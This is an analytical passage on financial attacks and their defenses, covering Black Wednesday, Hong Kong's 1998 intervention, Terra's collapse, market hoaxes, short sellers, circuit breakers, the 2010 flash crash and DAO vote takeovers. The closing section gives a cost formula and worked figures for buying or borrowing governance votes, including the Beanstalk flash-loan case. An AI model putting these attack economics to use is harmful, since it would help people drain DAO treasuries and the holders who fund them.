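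Naef's *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* reconstructs the crisis from the Bank of England's archives. On the evening of September 15, news agencies reported that Helmut Schlesinger, the head of Germany's central bank, thought a wider realignment of currencies would have worked better than devaluing the Italian lira alone two days earlier. The pound fell below its floor overnight. The Bank of England spent over £1 billion supporting it by 9 a.m. on September 16, later known as Black Wednesday. The government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent at 11 a.m., more than an hour after the usual time for such announcements, and traders took the delay as a sign of doubt. A second rise, to 15 percent, slowed the selling but did not lift the pound off its floor. Britain left the ERM that evening.

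Higher interest rates were a weak defense because the traders expected to win within days. At 15 percent a year, borrowing pounds costs about 0.04 percent a day. A trader who expected the pound to fall by 10 percent therefore paid only 0.4 percent of the possible gain for each day of waiting. In the currency game, this is a cost t of 0.004, and the peg falls unless its strength is above 0.996.

George Soros reportedly bet about $10 billion against the pound and made about $1 billion, but Naef gives more weight to Schlesinger's remarks. A measure of pressure on the pound rose from 2.5 on the Tuesday to 49.7 on the Wednesday, and the Bank of England's dealers had reported little to worry about the week before. But the measure is built from exchange rates, interest rates and the Bank's purchases, so it could not detect bets that traders had already placed, and the Bank's defense of the pound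 pushed it up. Soros had also met Schlesinger on September 8 and left convinced that the pound and the lira would fall. The remarks probably determined the timing of the crisis, but it is harder to believe that the pound would have been safe without them. *Imported or Home Grown*, by Naef and Barry Eichengreen, reports that pressure on European currencies had been building since before June.

Schlesinger wanted some currencies to devalue, but later said he regretted his part in the pound's fall. The biggest push may therefore have come from someone who had no money at stake and did not intend the result.

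#### What the defense cost

The Bank of England sold about $22 billion of foreign currency on Black Wednesday, and almost $40 billion over August and September, according to The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday*. The Bank received pounds in exchange, so it did not lose the whole amount, as Norman Lamont, the finance minister at the time, later pointed out in The Independent. It lost money because the pound fell before it could buy the foreign currency back. *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005), an internal Treasury paper, puts the loss at £3.3 billion. Officials calculated this by comparing the reserves with what they would have been worth without any intervention, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*.

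France spent even more, about $35 billion between September 17 and 25, and kept its peg. It bought all the reserves back over the next 23 trading days and made a small profit, since the franc had not fallen. Naef attributes France's successful defense to a more committed government and more help from Germany. The amount a defender can spend seems to matter less than whether traders believe it will keep spending. OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) recounts that British officials had warned as early as 1985 that intervention would be of very little use if the pound came under pressure.

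Britain also benefited from its defeat, because it could then cut interest rates in a recession. *The Exchange Rate* (Treasury, 2005), an official letter written after the exit, called the devaluation "a blessing in disguise". The attackers had made money by forcing a correction that many economists thought was overdue.

### Hong Kong in 1998

Hong Kong had pegged its dollar at 7.8 to the US dollar since 1983. When traders sold Hong Kong dollars, the peg's rules automatically drained money from the banking system, which raised interest rates and made further selling more expensive. During an attack on the currency in October 1997, the overnight rate briefly reached almost 300 percent a year. The attack faded, but the stock market also fell sharply.

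The following August, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), hedge funds exploited this defense. They had borrowed Hong Kong dollars in advance, so higher interest rates would not hurt them, and had bet that the Hang Seng share index would fall. If they then sold large amounts of the currency, interest rates would jump and share prices would drop, so they could profit even if the peg survived.

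In a speech that November, *Coping with Financial Turmoil*, the authority's chief executive at the time estimated that the funds had borrowed over HK$30 billion at a cost of about HK$4 million a day and held 80,000 short contracts on the index (Yam, 1998). Each 1,000-point fall would earn them HK$4 billion. If it came within 100 days, they would make HK$3.6 billion after interest. They gained a lot by borrowing early, since the same debt would have cost nearly HK$250 million a day at the peak interest rate of October 1997. The banks' balances with the authority were only about HK$2 billion, so even modest selling of Hong Kong dollars would push interest rates up.

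On August 14, the government began to buy shares and index futures. Norman Chan, who ran the operation, describes it in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019). The authority had never owned shares, so he called in three stockbrokers and had them open accounts the same day. The plan had to be secret because traders who knew what the government would buy could have bought first and sold to it at a higher price. On August 28, the last day, investors sold a record HK$79 billion of shares, and the authority was almost the only buyer. The index closed at 7,830, up 18 percent in two weeks. Chan believed the attackers had been trying to push it down to 4,000.

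If the estimate of 80,000 contracts is right, a fall to 4,000 would have earned the funds about HK$10.5 billion. Anyone who held that many contracts throughout the rise instead lost about HK$4.8 billion.

#### Whether the purchases stopped the attack

Yam credited the purchases with forcing the speculators out. But in Chan's account, traders still held more than 100,000 index futures contracts after the operation ended, and he feared another attack. In the weeks after Russia defaulted on its debts on August 17, banks cut their lending to hedge funds that had lost money there, and the funds had to close positions all over Asia. The speculators had mostly left Hong Kong by the end of October. The purchases probably kept the market up long enough for the loss of credit to force them out.

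There were also real reasons to expect a fall, since property prices had dropped by almost half and the economy was shrinking. Webb-site's *Our letter on the Government's market intervention* (1998), published during the operation, argued that hedge funds succeed only because they judge prices correctly, and asked why the government had not intervened during the earlier bubble. The figures for the attack come from the authority, which had to justify a very controversial decision. Positions that pay out when both interest rates rise and shares fall suggest a plan, but a fund that merely expected trouble might have held the same ones.

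Hedge funds' role elsewhere in the crisis is equally disputed. The International Monetary Fund played down their part in Thailand's 1997 devaluation because the funds had sold the baht late. The Reserve Bank of Australia replied in *The Impact of Hedge Funds on Financial Markets* that their bets against the baht came to almost 5 percent of Thailand's annual output.

Hong Kong spent HK$118 billion, about 18 percent of the fund that backed its currency, on the shares of 33 companies. This briefly made the government the largest shareholder in most of Hong Kong's biggest companies. The sequel to Chan's article, in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019) series, reports that the government sold most of the shares back to the public by 2002. It received HK$140.4 billion from the sales and HK$24.6 billion in dividends and other income, and still held shares worth HK$51.3 billion. The investment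 did very well only because the market recovered, and a longer slump would have left taxpayers with a large loss. The HKMA's annual report attributes the calmer markets of late 1998 partly to technical changes that September, which made interest rates harder to manipulate, and partly to better conditions abroad.

### Terra in 2022

TerraUSD was a cryptocurrency that Terraform Labs designed to be worth one dollar. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of a second cryptocurrency, Luna, which the system created on demand. For most of its life, TerraUSD had no dollars backing it. Redeeming a billion TerraUSD creates 12.5 million new Luna when Luna's price is $80, but a billion when it is $1. The more people redeem, the more Luna there is to sell, and the further its price falls.

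On May 7, 2022, a few large holders sold TerraUSD just after Terraform had withdrawn money from a trading pool that helped hold its price at a dollar. The price slipped, and other holders rushed to sell. Terraform's reserve of bitcoin and other assets was worth about $3 billion, too little to cover the more than $18 billion of TerraUSD in circulation. Within a week, TerraUSD and its linked currency, Luna, had lost nearly all their value, over $40 billion in total.

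Supporters of Terra blamed a coordinated attack by a trader who had bet against bitcoin and knew that Terraform would have to sell its reserve. The timing of the sales fits this account, and such an attack could have been very profitable. However, *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) traced the transactions and found manipulation by one outsider unlikely. Large holders had come to doubt that the system could last, and others could see them leaving on the public blockchain. Most TerraUSD was deposited in a scheme that paid nearly 20 percent interest, which Terraform had to subsidize.

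An earlier episode supports the view that bad design caused TerraUSD's collapse. When the currency slipped below a dollar in May 2021, a trading firm secretly bought large amounts to push the price back up, but Terraform's founder, Do Kwon, said that the algorithm had restored it. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025. Someone may still have attacked TerraUSD deliberately in 2022, but it had little resilience, since it had needed secret purchases to recover a year earlier.

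### False news

Driving down a price by spreading a lie can take much less money than doing it by selling. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old Californian, was losing nearly $100,000 on a short position in Emulex, a maker of networking equipment. He sent a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distributor where he had worked, saying that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. Financial news services repeated it. The shares fell by about 60 percent in 16 minutes, taking $2.2 billion off the company's value, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading in them. Jakob made about $240,000 and later received a 44-month prison sentence.

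The shares recovered most of the loss that afternoon, after Emulex denied the story. In terms of the fold model, the price moved a long way but stayed within its basin of attraction. The lasting losses fell on people who had sold near the bottom, including those whose brokers sold automatically once the price dropped below a set level.

Hoaxes that affect the whole market have moved prices by smaller percentages. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost about $136 billion, or roughly 1 percent, and regained it within minutes. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, moved the index by about 0.3 percent before the local fire department said there had been no explosion. No trader is known to have profited from either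 hoax, and the hackers may only have wanted attention.

A false headline in April 2025 had a much larger effect. Share prices were plunging over new US tariffs when social media accounts, and then news organizations, reported that the president was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of more than 4 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent, then fell back when the White House denied the report. The story seems to have come from a garbled interview, so it may not have been a hoax. Two days later, the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose by 9.5 percent, so traders had been roughly right about what a pause would be worth.

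These cases suggest that a lie does the most damage when investors already think it plausible and nobody can immediately check it. Anyone could find out within minutes whether the White House was on fire, but only a few officials knew what the president was considering.

### Short reports and the case for short sellers

Some short sellers bet that a company's share price will fall, then publish reports accusing the company of fraud or weakness. A report can mislead without being false if it leaves out facts that favor the company. In *Short and Distort* (2020), the law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 negative articles published under pseudonyms between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell and then rebounded sharply, and Mitts found unusual options trading around the time of publication. He estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per article. Writing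 style suggested that some authors had switched pseudonyms after losing credibility.

Carson Block, founder of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objected that Mitts had counted articles that were not short attacks. A rebound in the share price is also ambiguous, because an honest author can be wrong and investors can overreact to fair criticism. Authors can have innocent reasons to use pseudonyms too, because companies often sue their critics. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Block makes his living from short reports and Mitts has advised companies that short sellers targeted. I find the combination of rebounds and unusual options trading hard to dismiss, but it provides little evidence about short sellers who publish under their own names and have reputations to lose.

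Short sellers have also exposed serious frauds. Jim Chanos bet against the energy company Enron about a year before it collapsed in 2001. Short sellers and the *Financial Times* spent years questioning the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company. In 2019, the German regulator temporarily banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. The next year, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing.

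Famous cases of short sellers spotting misconduct could be lucky guesses, so evidence from many companies matters more. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Karpoff and Lou examined companies that regulators later penalized for misstating their accounts. Short selling in these companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and rose most where it was worst. Brunnermeier and Oehmke accept that short selling normally makes prices more accurate, and argue for restricting it only at banks close to their leverage limits.

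### GameStop and the squeeze on short sellers

Short sellers are also constrained because when the price rises, they get margin calls and have to buy shares to close their positions, which pushes the price up further. Traders call this a short squeeze. Hong Kong's authorities hoped for one in 1998 and asked the clearing house to make short sellers deliver their shares within two days, but the clearing house allowed five.

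In January 2021, small investors on Reddit encouraged each other to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. Short sellers had sold more shares than were available for public trading, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The Reddit users knew this from published data, and many said openly that they wanted to hurt the hedge funds betting against the company. The price rose from under $20 to a closing high of $347. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund with a large short position, lost 53 percent in a month and needed $2.75 billion from other investors.

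The US market regulator's staff later found that short sellers' purchases were only a small part of the buying, and that the price stayed high after many short sellers had closed their positions. Enthusiasm among ordinary buyers seems to have mattered more than the squeeze. On January 28, the clearing house that guarantees share trades demanded far more collateral from Robinhood, the app many of these buyers used. Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop but still let them sell, and the price fell by 44 percent that day.

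## Trading halts, price limits and short-sale bans

Robinhood improvised its restriction on GameStop, but exchanges and regulators have permanent rules for slowing a market, and traders can read those rules in advance. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses, slows or limits activity when a set condition is met.

The broadest American circuit breaker stops trading across the whole stock market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, describes how it works. Once a second, a computer system compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. If the index has fallen 7 percent, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

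A second American rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, applies to individual securities. For most of the day, shares in large companies can trade only within 5 percent of their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies, the band is 10 percent. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if, for 15 seconds, the lowest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band or the highest bid stays at the top.

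A price limit caps how far a price can move in a day but lets trading continue. Most shares on China's main exchanges, for example, cannot move more than 10 percent from the previous close. A share at its lower limit can still trade if somebody wants to buy at that price, but often nobody does, and sellers have to wait until the next day.

Short-sale bans restrict only short sellers, who bet that a price will fall. A milder US restriction, Rule 201, applies once a share has dropped 10 percent in a day. Until the end of the next day, short sellers can sell the share only above the highest current bid, so they can't push the price down by selling to one bidder after another.

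A trading firm can also have its own kill switch, which cancels all its orders and blocks new ones. In August 2012, the US firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the cause. A kill switch is useful in such a case because staff can use it before they understand the fault.

### Why a pause could help or hurt

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares price spirals in share markets to bank runs and calls halts the standard tool against them. A halt gives buyers time to notice that a share looks cheap, and gives traders with margin calls time to find cash. The fund in the margin-call example had to sell about twice as much in a thin market as in a deeper one, so a halt that brings in enough buyers could halve the forced selling. People can also use the time to find errors.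 When Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex, the company could deny the fake press release before more investors sold.

A drawback of halts is that people may sell sooner if they expect one. Suppose a fund must raise cash by this evening. Selling now costs it 0.5 percent more than waiting would, but if a halt closes the market for the rest of the day before the fund has sold, it must take out an emergency loan that costs 5 percent. The fund should sell now if the chance of a closure is above 10 percent. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost 1 percent, the fund can wait until the chance reaches 50 percent. Each fund that sells early pushes the price closer to the trigger, which gives the others more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Money market funds had the same problem with their gates.

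Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a model that a halt can increase price swings by making people trade too early. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a fuller model in which volatility rises drastically as the market nears the trigger, making a halt more likely. Optimistic investors in the model borrow to buy shares. Because they can't adjust their positions during a halt, they must reduce their debts before it begins, and they sell to people who value the shares less. According to an earlier summary of the work in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker can still leave investors better off overall if they trade mostly on irrational beliefs, but it does more harm if they trade mainly to share risks.

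Chen and colleagues also report market data that support the model, but the evidence from price limits is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that, over years of Chinese trading, activity calmed down as shares approached their limits. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports a magnet effect during the 2015 crash, based on the growing volume of sell orders in shares that had become hard to trade. That measure is ambiguous, because unfilled sell orders pile up at a price limit even if nobody rushed to sell before the price reached it. Both results could be right if traders fear getting stuck with their shares only when the whole market is falling.

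### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known pause stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 that traders use to bet on or insure against moves in the whole market. Two studies, both called *The Flash Crash*, reconstruct the afternoon of the pause. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the records of every account that traded the contract, while Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used every change in the list of waiting orders, timed to the millisecond.

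| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:42 | The contract's price, which has drifted down all day, begins to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts and the price stops falling |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
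| 2:55 | The futures contract is back at its level before the crash |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares have largely recovered |

The mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its share holdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were rapidly trading contracts with each other, which raised volume without adding lasting buyers. The program therefore sold faster as the market got worse, a reinforcing loop that its users presumably hadn't planned.

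Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. But they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, and one seller wanted to sell 75,000. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. In the fold model's terms, the market had almost no resilience left. Sales of only 1,100 contracts caused the last sharp drop, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 points to 6.5, according to testimony by the exchange's owner, CME Group.

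Stop orders sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds if a chain of these orders would have moved the price more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed, and the contract went on to gain more than 40 points.

The pause probably contributed to the recovery, but it may not have been the only cause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system labeled these trades as late, and prices began to recover almost immediately. Traders may have stopped buying because their data looked wrong and returned when they understood why. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation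 preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary.

The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered that day because it then required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 percent. A slightly bigger crash would not have triggered it either, because the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. Individual shares had no trading pauses, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Exchanges later canceled these trades. In response, regulators introduced single-stock pauses and rewrote the market-wide rule.

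### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' home, of helping to cause the flash crash by spoofing, or misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. Sarao offered to sell large numbers of E-mini contracts slightly above the market price and kept moving the offers so that nobody would accept them. Other traders would see heavy selling interest and lower their own prices, and Sarao could profit from the fall.

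Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). He admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme (Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). In 2020, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. In a separate settlement with the US futures regulator (CFTC, 2016), he admitted the allegations in its complaint, including that his trading had "directly contributed" to the crash (quoted in Nautilus, *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*).

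Aldrich and colleagues had argued earlier that year that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They confirmed that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the hour before it, but only at prices well away from the market price. They tested whether such distant imbalances predict prices on a range of days and found almost no effect. In their simulation, a large sale in an already nervous market could produce a flash crash without spoofing.

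Sarao's guilty plea is good evidence that he placed fake orders, but it doesn't settle whether they caused the crash. He had no special knowledge of the cause, and a defendant has reasons to accept the authorities' account as part of a deal. The authorities themselves say he had switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His orders could have done harm earlier by discouraging buyers, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to the orders. Even so, the mutual fund's sale explains more of the crash. Sarao was trying to move prices slightly, many times, and nothing suggests that he expected to crash the whole market.

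### August 2015 and January 2016

The new single-stock pauses had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to its basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares had not opened or were paused, so traders could not tell what the baskets were worth and stopped buying the funds. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only around 5 percent.

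Some pauses then slowed the recovery. When a fund reopened at a price that was far too low, the system set its new price band around that price, so a rise back to a sensible level could trigger another pause. The index was also unreliable, because it used the previous night's price for shares that hadn't opened on their main exchange. The index provider later began using prices from all exchanges.

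China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index was down 5 percent by early afternoon. About seven minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7 percent. On January 7, both halts came within half an hour of the opening, and the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

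This is the clearest apparent case of a magnet effect. The second trigger was only 2 percentage points beyond the first, so anyone who didn't sell in the few minutes after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, also concludes that the breakers failed on the two days. But investors had other reasons to sell, because China's currency was falling and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. Shares were even lower at the end of January, when the rule was no longer in force.

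China's regulators could have learned from a similar American mistake in 1997, when the US triggers were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. On October 27, the index fell 350 points, or 4.5 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. The Dow reached the second trigger 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day with the index down only 7.2 percent. The stock market regulator's staff concluded that the triggers were much too low, since the Dow had fallen 4.5 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. The Working Group adds that having the two triggers so close together may have contributed to the selling.

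### The four halts of March 2020

The US market-wide rule did not stop trading again until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in ten days. All four halts were at the 7 percent level:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
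| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Before the halts, prices fluctuated far more than usual from second to second, but soon afterwards they fluctuated only about as much as on other turbulent days that spring. Every stock in the index resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The auctions on halt days attracted about as many shares in total as ordinary opening auctions in January. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also studied the halts and found that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased afterwards.

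These results are encouraging, but they don't show what would have happened without the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are normally most volatile and would probably have calmed anyway. Exchanges and trading firms also had an interest in a good report on their own rules. On each of the four days, the index later fell below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts slowed the fall at best. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Hui Chen, who co-developed the magnet-effect model, asked whether trading needed to stop so often during a real economic shock.

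The Working Group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. Its argument was that prices kept falling after the first halt and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. This is a weak test, because the magnet effect concerns how people behave before a halt. On March 16, the market hit the trigger within about a second of opening, so nobody had time to rush to sell before the halt. March 18 was the only day when prices approached the trigger gradually, and one day is not enough to settle the question.

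Single-stock rules were triggered much more often than the market-wide one. More than 28 percent of the shares on the two main US exchanges had at least one Limit Up-Limit Down pause that month, compared with 1.4 percent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Almost 90 percent were subject to the Rule 201 limits on short selling.

### What short-sale bans did

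In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US banned most short selling of financial shares. The ban lasted about three weeks and eventually covered nearly 1,000 companies. Many other countries introduced their own bans, on different dates and for different shares, while others did not. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) used these differences to compare more than 16,000 shares in 30 countries.

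"Short-Selling Bans Around the World: Evidence from the 2007–09 Crisis" reports that the bans made shares more expensive to trade by widening the gap between buying and selling prices. The damage was greatest for small companies and for shares without listed options, which give investors another way to bet on a fall. Prices also took longer to reflect bad news. The bans did not support prices, except possibly those of American financial companies.

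Even that exception is doubtful, because the US government announced a plan to buy banks' troubled assets at almost the same time as the ban, which could explain why their shares rose. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found no similar rise in the shares of companies added to the list later. The ban did reduce short selling, which fell by about 77 percent for large companies on the list. Christopher Cox, who headed the regulator at the time, said a few months later that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits.

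Regulators tend to ban short selling when shares are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of shares with and without a ban could make a useful ban look harmful. To avoid this problem, *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (Beber, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) matched banks under a ban with similar banks that had none, in 2008 and in the European debt crisis of 2011. The estimated risk of default rose more at the banks under a ban, especially the weaker ones. Perhaps investors took the ban as a sign that regulators were worried. Six European countries banned short selling again in March 2020, and *Banning Cassandra from the Market?* (Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2020) found lower liquidity and worse returns in the shares covered by the bans.

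This record is evidence against the idea that short sellers were the main cause of those price falls. It doesn't directly test Brunnermeier and Oehmke's narrower proposal for banks close to their leverage limits, but the weaker banks in the matched comparison, which did worst, are roughly the ones they had in mind.

### What the record suggests about design

A pause should be long enough for buyers to learn what they need to know. Five seconds was enough in 2010, when there was no news to assess and computers did most of the trading. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short after a major announcement. Very long closures have a poor record. Hong Kong shut its stock exchange for the rest of the week after the crash of October 19, 1987, and when it reopened the following Monday, the index fell by a third that day.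 The first American market-wide rule, in 1988, set halts of one and two hours, which regulators have since cut to 15 minutes.

Triggers need to be far apart, and the first should be beyond the range of an ordinary bad day. The gap between the first and second triggers was 2 percentage points in China and less than 3 in the US in 1997, and both markets fell that far within minutes. The US gap is now 6 points. On March 16, 2020, the index came within a percentage point of the second trigger but didn't reach it. Another option is to make the trigger harder to anticipate. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt that depends on volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect. The futures exchange's software in 2010 was also less predictable than a fixed daily limit, because it responded to a sudden lack of buyers.

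Halts also work better when linked markets stop together. In March 2020, the futures exchange halted trading manually about a minute after the stock exchanges did, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Futures had also hit their own 5 percent overnight limit before three of the four halts, so traders could not tell how far shares were likely to fall at the opening. The exchange has since widened that limit to 7 percent, and it now reopens futures five minutes before shares so that buyers have a price to work from. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, points out that coordinated rules still don't apply outside regular hours.

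A halt in trading should not stop payments. Traders who have lost money still owe it during a halt, and the firms they owe may need it to pay their own debts. On October 20, 1987, the Chicago futures exchange's clearing house was hours late in paying about $1.5 billion to two Wall Street firms, and rumors spread that it had failed. A rule that froze these payments during a halt could make a sound firm default for lack of cash. Closing a bank does even more damage, because its customers lose access to the money they use for wages and food, as Greeks did in 2015.

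## Takeovers of decentralized organizations by vote

Someone attacking a DAO can often find out from public records how big a push will work, instead of having to guess as they would with a bank or a market.

### From proposal to execution

A DAO keeps its money in programs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that no single party controls. One token usually carries one vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the rules of 48 large DAOs, half of which vote on the blockchain itself. In these, a decision typically goes through five steps:

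1. Somebody with enough tokens submits a proposal, which contains a description for people to read and instructions for the software to run.
2. After a delay of up to a week, the software records how many tokens everyone holds. Some DAOs have no delay.
3. Token holders, or delegates whom they have chosen, vote for several days.
4. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and reaches the quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid.
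5. The instructions run, either at once or after a timelock, a compulsory delay between the vote and its execution.

The software counts the votes, but it cannot judge whether the proposal is good for the DAO or whether the description is honest.

The other 24 DAOs vote for free on a website and rely on a few trusted people to carry out the result. Those people can block a malicious proposal by not carrying it out, but they can also block a popular one.

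### When a takeover pays

Suppose an attacker needs n votes, buys the tokens at an average price b and sells them afterwards at s. If the vote can move assets that the attacker could sell for V, a successful takeover pays when

V > n(b − s) + fees

The number n has to reach the quorum and also exceed the votes against.

Attacking a DAO can be profitable even if the tokens needed cost more than its treasury holds, because the attacker can resell them afterwards. If a DAO has 100 million tokens priced at $1, a quorum of 4 percent and a treasury of $3 million, the 4 million tokens needed to reach the quorum cost $4 million. An attacker who could resell them for 80 cents each would lose only $800,000. Borrowing the tokens for a week at 10 percent a year would cost about $7,700 in interest, although the attacker would have to put up collateral. Lowering the quorum to 1 percent would cut these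 costs by three quarters if few people voted against the attacker. The minimum cost of an attack, which Behzadan and Munir use to measure vulnerability, is therefore easier to estimate for a DAO than for a bank.

Low turnout reduces the number of tokens an attacker needs to win a vote. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that an average of only 5 percent of all tokens were used in recent votes at 26 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Small holders have little reason to vote, since reading proposals takes time, voting on the blockchain requires a fee, and their votes rarely change the result. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) collected 122,307 proposals from 16,427 DAOs, an average of about seven each, so many of these DAOs probably vote very rarely.

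Large holders could outvote an attacker, and there are often only a few of them. An analysis of 872 DAOs, cited in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), found that founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.54 percent of them. But according to the same review, people who could change an outcome rarely do. Large holders can also be the threat. At six of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, at least one holder had more tokens than all the delegated votes combined.

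A token can also be worth less than its share of the treasury. A holder with 5 percent of the tokens usually can't withdraw 5 percent of the money. Neodyme's *How to Hack a DAO* points out that someone who controls a DAO's votes may be able to take everything, whereas someone who buys 51 percent of a company still owes the other owners their share.

Several attackers in 2026 needed far fewer votes than a large DAO's delegates hold, and some took money that was never in a treasury. Most DAOs had looked like poor targets in March 2024, when only one of the 26 had a treasury worth more than its delegated votes. That comparison excludes the DAO's own tokens from its treasury, because their price would probably collapse after an attack.

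### Four earlier takeovers

Steem was a social media blockchain whose token holders elected the 20 main operators that processed its transactions. In February 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind it, along with about a fifth of all the tokens. The company had said it would not vote with these tokens, and the operators froze them in case Sun tried to. On March 2, three cryptocurrency exchanges helped Sun replace the operators by voting with their customers' tokens. The new operators unfroze Sun's tokens.

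Many users then left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that kept their balances but excluded Steemit's stake. Sun had bought the company openly, so the stronger complaint was against the exchanges, which had voted with their customers' tokens. Steem's new operators later seized about $5 million of tokens from opponents, so both sides interfered with property when they had the votes.

On April 17, 2022, an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to briefly control the votes of Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to stay at one dollar. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy a two-thirds majority, enough to execute a proposal immediately under an emergency rule. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept about $76 million after repaying the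 loan.

The Beanstalk proposal had been public for a day, with a description promising a donation to Ukraine. But Beanstalk counted votes when it executed a proposal, so nobody could see the attacker's majority in advance. The project never got the money back, and it restarted that August with a small group of key holders in charge.

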